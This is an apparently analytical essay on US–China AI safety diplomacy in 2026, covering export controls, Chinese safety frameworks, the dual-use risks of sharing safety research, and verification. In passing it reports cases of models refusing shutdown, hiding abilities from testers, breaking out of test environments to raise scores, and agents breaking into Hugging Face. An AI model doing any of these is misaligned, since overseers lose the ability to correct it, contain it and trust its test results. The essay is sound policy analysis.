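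Bessent shares part of this view. On 20 November he called the American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. But a lead improves safety only if companies use the extra time for safety work. American companies compete with one another as well as with DeepSeek, and a company that held back a model for eight months of extra tests would probably lose customers to an American competitor long before a Chinese one caught up. American companies would have to slow down together to use the lead this way, and Washington has no rule requiring that. The argument is a good one for combining chip controls with domestic safety rules, but a weaker one against talks, because talks do not delay anyone's models.

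Doubts about China's promises have some basis. In September 2015, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets. Security companies saw fewer such intrusions from China for a time, though the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of violating it. China's record on voluntary AI safety commitments is also mixed, since DeepSeek did not renew its own in 2025.

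A poor record is a stronger reason to insist on verification for any limit on AI development than to refuse an exchange of views. The Americans would lose little from such an exchange if the Chinese were insincere, and might even learn what Beijing wanted them to believe.

Better evidence supports the fear that Beijing will use talks to win relief from export controls. In 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that extended export restrictions to the affiliates of certain listed organisations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) then suspended the rule for a year, until 9 November 2026, as part of a trade truce between Trump and Xi. Two months later, Washington eased restrictions on H200 sales. Washington has evidently been willing to bargain with export controls, and Bessent runs both the AI talks and the trade talks.

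But the suspension came out of a trade negotiation, and the H200 decision came eight months before the governments announced an AI dialogue. Since that announcement, the main change to the chip controls has been the November rule, which tightened them. Four days after the rule came out, Bessent, back from Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, described an agreement on human control of military AI. In this case, at least, the administration did not hold back a new restriction to protect the talks. A hawk could reply that the dialogue is only a few months old, and that Beijing will ask for more once Washington has something to lose by ending it.

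### Strict controls and narrow talks

Bessent argues for cooperating with China on AI while still competing with it. He said the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", because neither country gives up an advantage by keeping a person involved in a major military operation. He also said the administration was curtailing China's remote access to advanced chips. His position is consistent as long as the talks cover only dangers that both governments would want to avoid anyway.

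Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that the relationship allows, according to VOA. He thinks cooperation is difficult because the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called a conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit".

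Current law allows this approach, because officials can discuss risks and published research without an export licence. Joint work on secret tests would be much harder to arrange and would expose the Americans involved to accusations of helping a rival. Strict controls may even make it politically easier for officials to talk to China. Bessent can point to the November rule when members of Congress ask whether he is soft on China, but a scientist at the US center or a university who wanted to meet with the Beijing Academy has no similar defense.

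## Why does Beijing distrust American proposals, and how strong is its own commitment?

Chinese scientists who want to meet with Americans also have worries. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, asked in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) for meetings where experts from both countries could disagree openly without political consequences for themselves or their institutions. Singer and colleagues counted hawkish attitudes in both countries as an obstacle. In China, hawks often suspect that Americans talk about AI safety to slow China down.

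### A slowdown proposed by the leader

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk made similar calls the same weekend. Amodei wrote that a global slowdown would require China's cooperation. He also warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" and wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026).

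Chinese state newspapers focused on the restrictions. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". According to CNA, China Daily described the three executives' calls as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared their plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

Beijing's suspicion has some logic. A pause of equal length in both countries would preserve the American lead, so China would have to remain behind until the pause ended. If Washington kept its chip controls during the pause, American companies could keep buying computing power that their Chinese competitors could not, and would end the pause with a larger advantage.

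The charge that the proposals were part of a coordinated American plan is weaker. The day after Amodei's essay came out, Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, saying that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He would have been unlikely to do this if he wanted to use a slowdown to contain China. The executives were also proposing to slow their own companies.

### The Foreign Ministry's two answers

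A Reuters reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about the calls on 14 September. Guo replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*. He did not say whether China would consider slowing down.

Guo was probably answering Amodei's claim, which the reporter had also mentioned, that a Chinese advantage would endanger American national security. The Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* supports this reading, since it translates him as objecting to "threat narratives" instead of fear-mongering. But an American reader could easily conclude that he was dismissing the risks of AI.

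Bloomberg then asked the ministry to clarify, and to say how China assessed the risk of someone using AI to produce biological weapons. Guo's reply was much milder. He said the speed of AI development made it all the more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026*. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that he also said no single country or company could find effective solutions on its own.

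Guo still took no position on slower development, and he spoke of misuse in general without mentioning biological weapons. He may have been leaving Xi Jinping room to negotiate, since Xi was due to meet Trump nine days later. After that meeting, the ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" on super intelligence, according to Mint, and confirmed that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI. The first answer was therefore a poor guide to what Beijing was willing to do.

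### Export controls as a safety risk

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that each country wants to make sure the other cannot cut off its technology. If Washington wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting its access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

Chinese standards officials have gone further and classified export controls as an AI risk. In its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on the day of Guo's first answer, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 accuses "certain countries" of using technological monopolies and export controls to obstruct the global AI supply chain, which could leave others without chips, software or services. The accusation appears in a section on supply-chain security, in the same chapter as the risks of models inventing facts or deceiving their testers. If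 an American delegation proposed going through China's list of AI risks, its own government's export controls would therefore be on the list.

Xi made a similar complaint in Shanghai in July, objecting to the "overstretching" of national security (Ng and Chan, 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, Associated Press). Xiao describes growing mistrust over the summer. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Washington argued about whether Chinese companies had distilled American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. China's Commerce Ministry accused the Americans of double standards and "AI hegemonism". The United States also restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba told its staff to stop using the model.

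It is hard to know how much of this Chinese officials believe and how much they say because it is useful. An official who wants better chips has good reason to say that chip controls endanger safety talks, whether or not that is true. Xiao also faults Beijing, writing that it had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the renewed dialogue and had left the Americans to shape much of it. Export controls do not explain that omission, and the criticism is notable coming from a scholar at a leading Beijing university.

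### Taiwan and the arms-control talks

China has broken off talks with the United States over disputes about other matters. The two governments held consultations on arms control and nonproliferation on 6 November 2023, and the Americans wanted another round. On 17 July 2024, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian announced that China would "hold off discussion" of one because Washington kept selling weapons to Taiwan (Liang, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, 2024). The ministry said the sales had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" and held the United States entirely responsible (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024).

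Lin said China was ready to keep communicating about arms control on the basis of mutual respect, according to Asia News Network's *Beijing suspends arms control consultations with US* (2024). But he was asking the Americans to change their conduct on other issues before officials could discuss nuclear weapons, which endanger China too. Beijing similarly suspended climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. A large arms sale to Taiwan could plausibly interrupt the AI dialogue in the same way.

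Chinese officials regard Taiwan as a core interest and say that US arms sales to the island destroy the trust that arms control needs. That argument is easier to make about nuclear weapons than about a runaway software agent, so Beijing might treat AI safety differently.

Beijing has also been selective about which contacts it suspends. Four months after it halted nuclear consultations between officials, Xi agreed with Biden in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The November 2026 rule on rented computing did not visibly disrupt the understanding on military AI either, so new chip restrictions do not always seem to provoke the same reaction as weapons for Taiwan.

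### The United Nations and Shanghai

Beijing would rather discuss AI in larger groups, and Guo called the United Nations the "main channel" for governing it. In late 2025 *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a paper by experts at the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, proposed a UN-centred system. The United States could choose who attended the first meeting of AI safety institutes because it was the host, but it cannot choose who attends a UN meeting. Developing countries make up most of the UN's membership, and many have more reason to want access to AI than limits on the most advanced models.

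The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026, is outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave it some of the UN's standing by attending the signing ceremony. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that eight more countries soon joined the 29 founders, that most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance.

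So far, WAICO mainly offers its members help with adopting AI. Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) emphasises a stronger voice for developing countries and 5,000 training places. WAICO could still matter for safety, because TC260's principle on international cooperation names it as a platform for aligning countries' rules and technical standards, and does not mention the UN.

Xiao writes that some people in Washington see WAICO as China's response to Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 with partners such as Japan and South Korea to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. The comparison is understandable because each initiative centers on a great power and offers other countries a way to obtain AI. Pax Silica does this through trusted suppliers, and WAICO through training and open models. The Trump administration wants the world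 to run on American technology, and a country whose engineers train on Chinese models may not need it. Some commentary on China also encourages the comparison. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) describes "two divergent paths", one based on WAICO and the other on American export controls.

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, five months before Pax Silica existed, so WAICO cannot have begun as a response to it. WAICO is a treaty organisation open to any sovereign state, whereas Pax Silica is a supply-chain arrangement among chosen partners, and a country could in principle want both. They compete more for influence than to do the same work. American and Chinese testers are unlikely to compare results in either, since the United States is outside WAICO and China is outside Pax Silica.

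### What China has done at home

Chinese leaders have discussed the dangers of AI in settings that matter to the Communist Party. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's two dozen most senior leaders, held a study session on AI. Xi spoke of unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also called for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software. That June, Singer and colleagues wrote that a recent speech by Xi suggested CnAISDA's experts might be influencing the leadership. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi repeated his call for early warning and emergency response, and said that AI must always remain under human control.

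The national safety frameworks have become more specific about that danger:

- In 2024 the drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that obtained outside resources, copied itself and sought power.
- In 2025 they added that such a system might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control one of their principles, according to The Straits Times. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, also saw growing concern about the misuse of open-source models.
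- In 2026 they wrote that AI was already showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people might be unable to predict or control where this led. They promised to study shared rules for catastrophic risks.

In its 2026 framework, TC260 cites reports of models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to raise their scores. It also admits that users can remove the safeguards from open models and that no developer can repair every copy. Chinese companies rely heavily on open models, so this admission means more than a general warning about AI would.

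Seventeen companies also signed China's voluntary AI safety commitments in December 2024, agreeing to measures such as red-teaming their models.

The frameworks are guidance, but regulators have begun to set firmer requirements for AI agents. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. Users must keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported that officials are also drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI said would be the first in the world.

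### Growth, testing and secrecy

TC260 also calls innovation and development the "first priority" of its framework. This fits the government's attitude since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, soon met with both Xi and Premier Li, and Singer and colleagues found that the government increasingly treated AI as a source of economic growth. A safety rule that delayed a successful Chinese model would compete with that priority. The rules for agents have probably met less resistance because a company can often add a way to stop an agent without making its model less capable.

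Some official Chinese measures on AI do less than they appear to. The AI clause China added to its Cybersecurity Law created no new legal requirements, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI. A standards body issued guidelines for AI emergencies but mentioned frontier risks only briefly. A later issue of the newsletter reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that humans could lose control of highly advanced AI, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely to happen soon. The think tank made that ranking before the escapes of 2026 and may have revised it since.

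Public testing is another weakness. Singer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that CnAISDA's work abroad had not yet led to rigorous safety evaluations of frontier models at home, and that the quality of its members' tests was sometimes unclear. There has been some progress. The Chinese think tank that gave loss of control a low ranking also tested coding models and published the unflattering finding that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

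Chinese regulators do not normally publish the safety assessments that developers file with them, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because it avoided forbidden political subjects. A 2024 revision of the state-secrets law also protects "work secrets", which are unclassified information whose release could cause harm. A Chinese researcher who knew of a dangerous test result could not easily be sure she was free to mention it to a foreigner. Washington has also become more secretive, with its classified cyber benchmark and its halt to most public test reports, but American companies, journalists and members of Congress still disclose much that the government does not.

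### Genuine concern or a seat at the table

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects Chinese statements as evidence of a real desire to coordinate. MIRI is an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, so it has a strong interest in finding China willing. Statements alone also cannot establish sincerity. Singer and colleagues thought that the experts behind CnAISDA were genuinely worried but that the government backed them mostly to take part in global discussions.

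Sincere concern about AI and rivalry with the United States can lead Chinese officials to make the same statements. In March 2026 a Defence Ministry spokesman said that humans must control all weapons that use AI, to avoid "technological runaway", according to China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. He may have been sincere, but he was also making China look more responsible than the United States.

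Actions that cost Beijing something would be better evidence. The table sets out what each motive would lead one to expect.

| Area | If officials fear the risks | If they mainly want a seat at the table | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules at home | Binding tests that can delay a leading Chinese model | Voluntary promises and broad principles | Requirements for agents; a mandatory standard still in draft |
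| Test results | Regular reports, including bad news about Chinese models | Many frameworks, few results | Some critical tests of coding models |
| Institutions | Staff and money for frontier testing | A body that mostly attends conferences | CnAISDA had no staff or budget of its own in 2025 |
| Accidents | Early disclosure of Chinese failures | Warnings mainly about foreign models | The state security minister's warning about American models |

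China's rules for AI agents are the best evidence that Beijing is genuinely concerned about AI safety. They apply inside China, and regulators issued them two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so they were not a response to that incident. But the rules also serve Beijing's older interest in controlling what software does, and they do not require independent testing of the most capable models. CnAISDA's lack of resources suggests a weaker commitment, though officials might have chosen to fund its member institutions instead.

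Beijing's concern about losing control of AI seems real and is probably growing, but it has not yet outweighed economic growth in a case where Beijing had to choose. The clearest evidence of commitment would be a Chinese regulator holding back a leading model for safety reasons unrelated to political content and explaining why, because a government that only wanted a role in international talks would have little reason to do that.

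Beijing's sincerity matters most for sharing test methods, because a partner that joined only for appearances would have no reason to send its best testers or act on what they learned.

### Is the hawkishness symmetrical?

The distrust is mutual, but Beijing has more reason to complain about restrictions on its AI industry. Washington does more to restrict the other country's industry, partly because American and allied companies supply chips and equipment that China cannot yet replace. Congress keeps proposing further limits. China's measures against American AI, such as the warning about Claude, have been smaller.

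Chinese officials also speak more warmly of cooperation in general than the Trump administration does, which may make them look less hawkish than they are. American hawks give public speeches and introduce bills, while disagreements inside the Chinese government mostly stay private. Outsiders hear the Foreign Ministry's appeals for openness but rarely learn what the security services said beforehand.

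American suspicion mainly limits what experts can share once they meet, through export licences, lists and the fear of losing federal money, while Chinese suspicion is more likely to stop the meetings. An American bill to restrict cooperation takes months to pass, and its opponents can fight it in public, as the universities did with the SAFE Research Act. China put off the nuclear talks simply by having Lin Jian announce it at a press briefing.

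## Can safety knowledge be shared without strengthening a rival?

American officials have a technical reason as well as political ones for limiting what scientists may tell their Chinese colleagues. Much AI safety research is dual-use, meaning it can also improve a rival's military or commercial capability. The problem would remain even if both governments were sincere about safety.

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research organisation RAND, gives several examples of safety work that could also strengthen a rival. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers that earn higher ratings. A developer can use this method to teach a model American values or Communist Party ideology. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could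 become training material for a model that carries them out. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has occasionally inspired more efficient designs. Such designs are especially useful to developers who are short of chips, as many Chinese developers are.

RAND also argues that a real safety improvement could increase the danger. An army may give more important jobs to an AI system it finds easier to control, just as a driver with better "seatbelts and brakes" may drive faster. If the system is still unreliable, using it more widely could cause more accidents than the improvement prevents. This concern is more serious for weapons than for chatbots. DeepSeek released models despite their weak safeguards, so withholding safety methods from Chinese companies does not keep unsafe products off the market.

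The usual reply is that China's researchers are good enough to discover most of these methods themselves. RAND partly accepts this but says that even a few months' lead could matter, particularly if AI progress speeds up. The reply is strongest for methods that are already public, such as RLHF, which Chinese developers have used for years and Americans can no longer withhold. The dual-use objection applies mostly to work that American companies and agencies have not yet published.

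### Four risks of working together

Scott Singer, who co-wrote the Carnegie study of CnAISDA, was also one of the 22 authors of a more technical analysis of the dual-use problem, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). It separates four risks:

- **Advancing AI in general.** Joint safety work could make models more capable everywhere, including at dangerous tasks. RLHF, for example, improves a model's performance along with its safety.
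- **Helping the rival more.** The country that is behind could learn more from the exchange and narrow the gap.
- **Revealing secrets.** To estimate what an AI-assisted cyberattack would do to a country's infrastructure, researchers may need to know that infrastructure's weaknesses.
- **Sabotage or espionage.** A partner could hide a backdoor in shared software or misuse computers that the other side provided for safety research.

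An American official would probably worry most that sharing safety knowledge would narrow the US lead. Chinese companies already publish many of their models, so a Chinese official might worry more about what visitors could learn inside a Chinese data center.

Bucknall and colleagues judged four kinds of work against these risks, based on the technical features of each and historical examples rather than experiments or probability estimates. They found fewer problems with research on verification (ways to check claims about AI systems) and with shared protocols (written procedures and good practice) than with shared infrastructure or model testing. They did not advise against the riskier kinds, and they did not compare benefits, so low-risk work may still have little value.

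Shared infrastructure is risky mainly because it has so many uses. A computing cluster large enough for serious safety experiments could also train a dangerous model. But testing software, such as Britain's Inspect or Singapore's Project Moonshot, probably reveals little about either country's own systems. The international network of institutes used both in a trial exercise.

### A test set, a procedure and an inspection

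The risks depend on what the two countries exchange. The table extends the reasoning of Bucknall and colleagues to three specific activities.

| Risk | Exchanging a biological-misuse test set | Comparing general testing procedures | Developing ways to verify an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing AI in general | Low to moderate | Low | Low |
| Helping the rival more | High | Low, except for ways to draw out a model's best performance | Low, if the method only confirms what both sides already know |
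| Revealing secrets | High | Low | Low for research, higher for inspections |
| Sabotage or espionage | Low for the test itself, higher for joint testing | Low | Moderate |

A biological-misuse test set is a collection of questions and tasks used to assess whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. A developer who wanted a model with that ability could use the score to measure progress, although testing alone does not improve the model. The choice of questions could also reveal which steps a government's experts think are hardest for an attacker. Agencies would want to keep that information from everyone, including less careful laboratories in allied countries.

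Exchanging the questions could also spoil the test. A developer who had them could train a model to refuse only those questions, and the model would pass while remaining dangerous. The two governments would do better to exchange broad conclusions, such as what kinds of help they test for and what they do when a model fails. Bucknall and colleagues also point to early experiments with secure environments that keep test data private during an evaluation. In principle, American testers could use such an environment to run a secret test on a Chinese model without showing anyone the questions. But both governments would have to trust the environment, and these early experiments are far from establishing that trust.

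Bucknall and colleagues suggest choosing subjects that involve no secrets, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. Tests of this kind are technically safe to share, but they are among the most politically difficult because the two governments disagree about which answers to political questions count as faults.

Sharing general testing procedures avoids most of these problems. Testers could compare how many attempts they give a model, how they report uncertainty, and how they check whether a model saw the test questions during training, which would inflate its score. Much of this knowledge is already public. Comparing procedures would also be useful, as the disagreement over DeepSeek V4 Pro showed.

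The sensitive part is elicitation, the methods testers use to get the best performance from a model. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. American testers could withhold new methods like this, but then they and their Chinese counterparts might get different scores for the same model without knowing why.

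Countries can also use shared procedures to favour their own companies, though Bucknall and colleagues consider such misuse the exception. They say that Chinese actors promoted advantageous standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and that China could then enforce these standards on foreign companies operating there.

Verification is different because it confirms a specific claim, such as one about how much computing power a company used to train a model. An inspector can check whether a company trained its model on a particular dataset without learning what other data the company used. The Open Skies Treaty applied a similar principle by letting countries fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Limiting what inspectors learn would be harder at data centers, because they might also find out about the hardware and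 security systems.

A country that helps design a verification method could hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to fake compliance. To reduce this risk, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the method in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. A secret method would be of no use anyway, because neither government would rely on something it could not examine. A biological test set, by contrast, becomes less useful as more people see it. This difference is the main reason verification research is better suited to cooperation between rivals. Publication also generally puts the research outside American export rules.

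However, verification research is still immature. Methods that prove mathematically how software will behave do not yet work for large language models, and proposals for checking computing use through the chips themselves are at an early stage. The United States and China also have no agreed limit on training to verify. Werbach suggests related research into digital fingerprints that could show which open model an attacker had used. This work would not require an agreed limit. Both governments would want to identify the model, but attackers would also read the published research.

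### What the two countries' documents have in common

To have something to talk about, two governments need common ground as well as low-risk topics. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects that both countries already describe in similar ways. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards and company papers. They read these in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or form of governance discussed. Two of the researchers then independently graded each overlap between the countries and settled disagreements by discussion.

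Of the eight risks tracked, documents from the two countries overlapped strongly on unreliable systems and a lack of transparency for users, and weakly only on privacy. On governance, documents from both countries strongly supported using AI to improve safety and bringing companies, experts and officials together. There was moderate agreement on testing, outside audits and registration, and little on legal liability or limiting access to data and computing power.

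Dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, were rated moderate. In American documents, the test was how much a model would add to what an attacker could already find on the internet. The Chinese think tank CAICT, in one of its tests, classed hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. A tester who counts forbidden answers could fail a model that gives attackers no real help, or pass one that helps them a great deal through answers that look harmless. Even if the two governments exchanged a biological test set, they might disagree about what counts as a bad result.

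These grades have several limitations. Siddiqui and colleagues did not formally measure how consistently their researchers sorted the passages. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's repealed order on AI. The Chinese position has also changed. The study found only some Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or escape human control, whereas TC260's 2026 framework discusses both dangers at length. Siddiqui and colleagues also acknowledged that the subjects two countries agree on may not be the most valuable ones to discuss.

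Saad Siddiqui worked on both studies while at the Safe AI Forum, which organises unofficial meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The studies are therefore not independent of each other, and the forum has an interest in finding topics for dialogue. The studies' recommendations are still fairly cautious. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend limiting talks on technical standards to the safety of commercial products and leaving out national security. They suggest that government officials discuss dangerous capabilities and how to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing model weights.

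Together, the two studies suggest that the United States and China can easily discuss reliability and transparency, because they agree about these topics and can leave out secrets. But both topics have less to do with catastrophe than biological weapons do.

In a January 2025 commentary, RAND also favours starting with less technical subjects, and thinks the Americans could learn something from such talks. At the time, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing the idea. A common definition of an incident would reveal little about either country's models, and would help if the governments later had to warn each other of one.

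### Locks for Soviet bombs

Supporters of cooperation often cite a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both countries clearly benefited from preventing an accidental war, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

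RAND adds that American and Soviet experts already had a record of contact, and that the lack of such contact with China and Pakistan made it harder to share the technology with them later. This is a good argument for getting to know Chinese testers before a crisis. American officials also worried that Pakistan would keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness if it had better control over them, which is an example of the seatbelt problem from before AI.

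The comparison with AI fails in important respects. A country can install a lock without making its bombs more powerful because the lock is separate from the explosive, whereas RLHF changes the model itself. The two governments also owned the weapons and could order their forces to fit the locks, but private companies build most frontier AI. Anyone who downloads an open model can also remove its safeguards.

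The most basic difference is that the Americans had a working warhead lock to share, and no one has an equivalent for AI. Bucknall and colleagues described current methods of controlling models as fragile in 2025, and the escapes of 2026 did not change that. For now, Americans can mostly offer partial methods and practical experience, such as how to contain a runaway agent. They could share much of this without losing much, but it would not protect China the way a lock protects a warhead.

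American nuclear scientists also worked with China. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) disputes the common American belief that China's nuclear weapons programme succeeded mainly through theft. China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, before the two countries resumed scientific exchanges in 1972. Hecker says later cooperation helped China build a modern nuclear regulator and better protect its nuclear materials. He spent much of his career in the American weapons complex, so he is well informed, but he also favours such contact.

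His history also shows how hard it is to keep safe subjects apart from dangerous ones. In 1978 and 1979 the Los Alamos laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, hosted Chinese delegations interested in basic physics and energy, and kept them away from classified work. But in January 1979 its director, Harold Agnew, had dinner in Washington with a distinguished Chinese physicist, Wang Ganchang, without knowing that Wang had led the experimental work on China's bomb.

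The Americans gained intelligence from these contacts too. Agnew later visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen, the first Westerner to do so. He brought home rock from the drilling there and gave it to Los Alamos, where scientists wanted to know how the ground affected the seismic signals from Chinese tests.

A critic of Hecker could point out that China's arsenal is now moving toward the size and quality of the American and Russian ones. The dates show that China did not need American cooperation to build its first weapons, but not how much it learned from later exchanges.

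### Has joint research grown?

Some people argue that AI researchers have already shown cooperation can survive bad relations. The China Focus prize essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) claims that research cooperation on AI governance "intensified" under Trump while policy cooperation broke down.

The essay supports this with a list of institutions and meetings, and it doesn't count joint publications. Two of its main examples, a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University (begun in 2019) and the International Dialogues on AI Safety (begun in 2023), predate Trump's return and are evidence that cooperation survived it. More recent events include a July 2025 meeting of the International Dialogues in Shanghai and a March 2026 workshop at Fudan University, where researchers from the Safe AI Forum and Chinese scholars compared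 their countries' rules for frontier AI. These events show that cooperation continues, but without a comparable count for earlier years they cannot show that it has grown.

Bucknall and colleagues present data on how often scientists in other countries co-authored AI safety papers with researchers at American institutions. China overtook Britain as the Americans' most frequent partner in 2017 and stayed ahead. Even so, a large majority of the American papers had no foreign co-author.

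These figures do not show whether cooperation intensified under Trump, because they exclude the incomplete data for 2023 and 2024 and so end before he returned to office. They also cover AI safety research, which overlaps with governance work but is not the same. A paper with Chinese and British co-authors counts once for each country. The data assign researchers to countries by institution, so a Chinese student at an American university counts as American, and her work with her supervisor does not count as cooperation with China.

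The essay's account of policy is also out of date. It said that no bilateral framework for AI had followed the trade truce of October 2025 and that there might not be one during this administration, but the two governments announced their dialogue in September 2026.

China Focus plausibly argues that research contacts lasted because private foundations pay for many of them and universities can arrange meetings without a diplomatic agreement. Climate cooperation depended much more on senior politicians, and shrank when Trump withdrew his support in his first term. But private money only partly protects research contacts from pressure such as the Pentagon's audits or Hawley's bill.

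### Scientists without a mandate

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has held at least twelve rounds. Its most concrete product is a glossary of AI terms used in national security, which the two institutions published in 2024 and updated in January 2026. The glossary gives American and Chinese definitions side by side without trying to merge them. This helps with ambiguous words such as *anquan* and reveals nothing that either military would want to hide.

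At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, scientists from both countries agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons. At a later meeting in Venice, they named verification as a promising area for cooperation. In 2025, 88 people from 11 countries signed the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety. These agreements show that Chinese and Western scientists can describe the dangers in the same terms, but none of them binds companies or governments.

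Unofficial meetings between scientists work best for the subjects that carry the least risk, such as published tests and ideas for verification. Most of the scientists do not know what the NSA or China's security ministry has found, and those who do cannot repeat it. Their meetings can help prepare for official technical talks but cannot replace them.

The scientists also struggle to influence policy. The essay says their authority comes partly from advising their governments, yet also finds that their cooperation takes place where it has "the least direct policy influence". In the United States, the researchers who meet with Chinese colleagues and the analysts who brief Congress on competition with China mostly belong to different circles. Chinese experts are closer to the state, which gives them better access but leaves foreign partners unsure whether a colleague is giving his own opinion.

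The essay proposes that NIST and TC260 appoint people to keep in touch with the unofficial dialogues, and that governments hire more of the participants. The first would take few resources and would give the glossary a route into official standards. The second would be difficult in Washington, as Collin Burns's brief time at the US center suggests, and a candidate known for meetings in Beijing might not be hired at all.

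Nuclear security shows that unofficial contact can continue for years without leading to official cooperation. China and the United States jointly opened a training center outside Beijing in 2016, but their rivalry has since derailed official cooperation, according to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Experts from the two countries met at the center again in July 2026, as part of an unofficial dialogue that has run since 2018.

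## How did the two governments come to open an AI dialogue in 2026?

Unofficial contacts helped prepare the official AI talks of 2026. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI, sounded out his Chinese counterparts on American proposals before the September summit, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. He acted as a go-between and did not negotiate. The official dialogue itself grew out of meetings between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, and out of the trade negotiations around them.

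### Beijing in May

Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first American president to do so in nine years. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says the summit made the two countries' approach to AI more pragmatic, but little is publicly known about what the leaders said on the subject.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest American account. He told CNBC that the two countries were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models, and that he did not think the talks would be happening if China were leading in AI, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted to base the guardrails on "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then spread them around the world.

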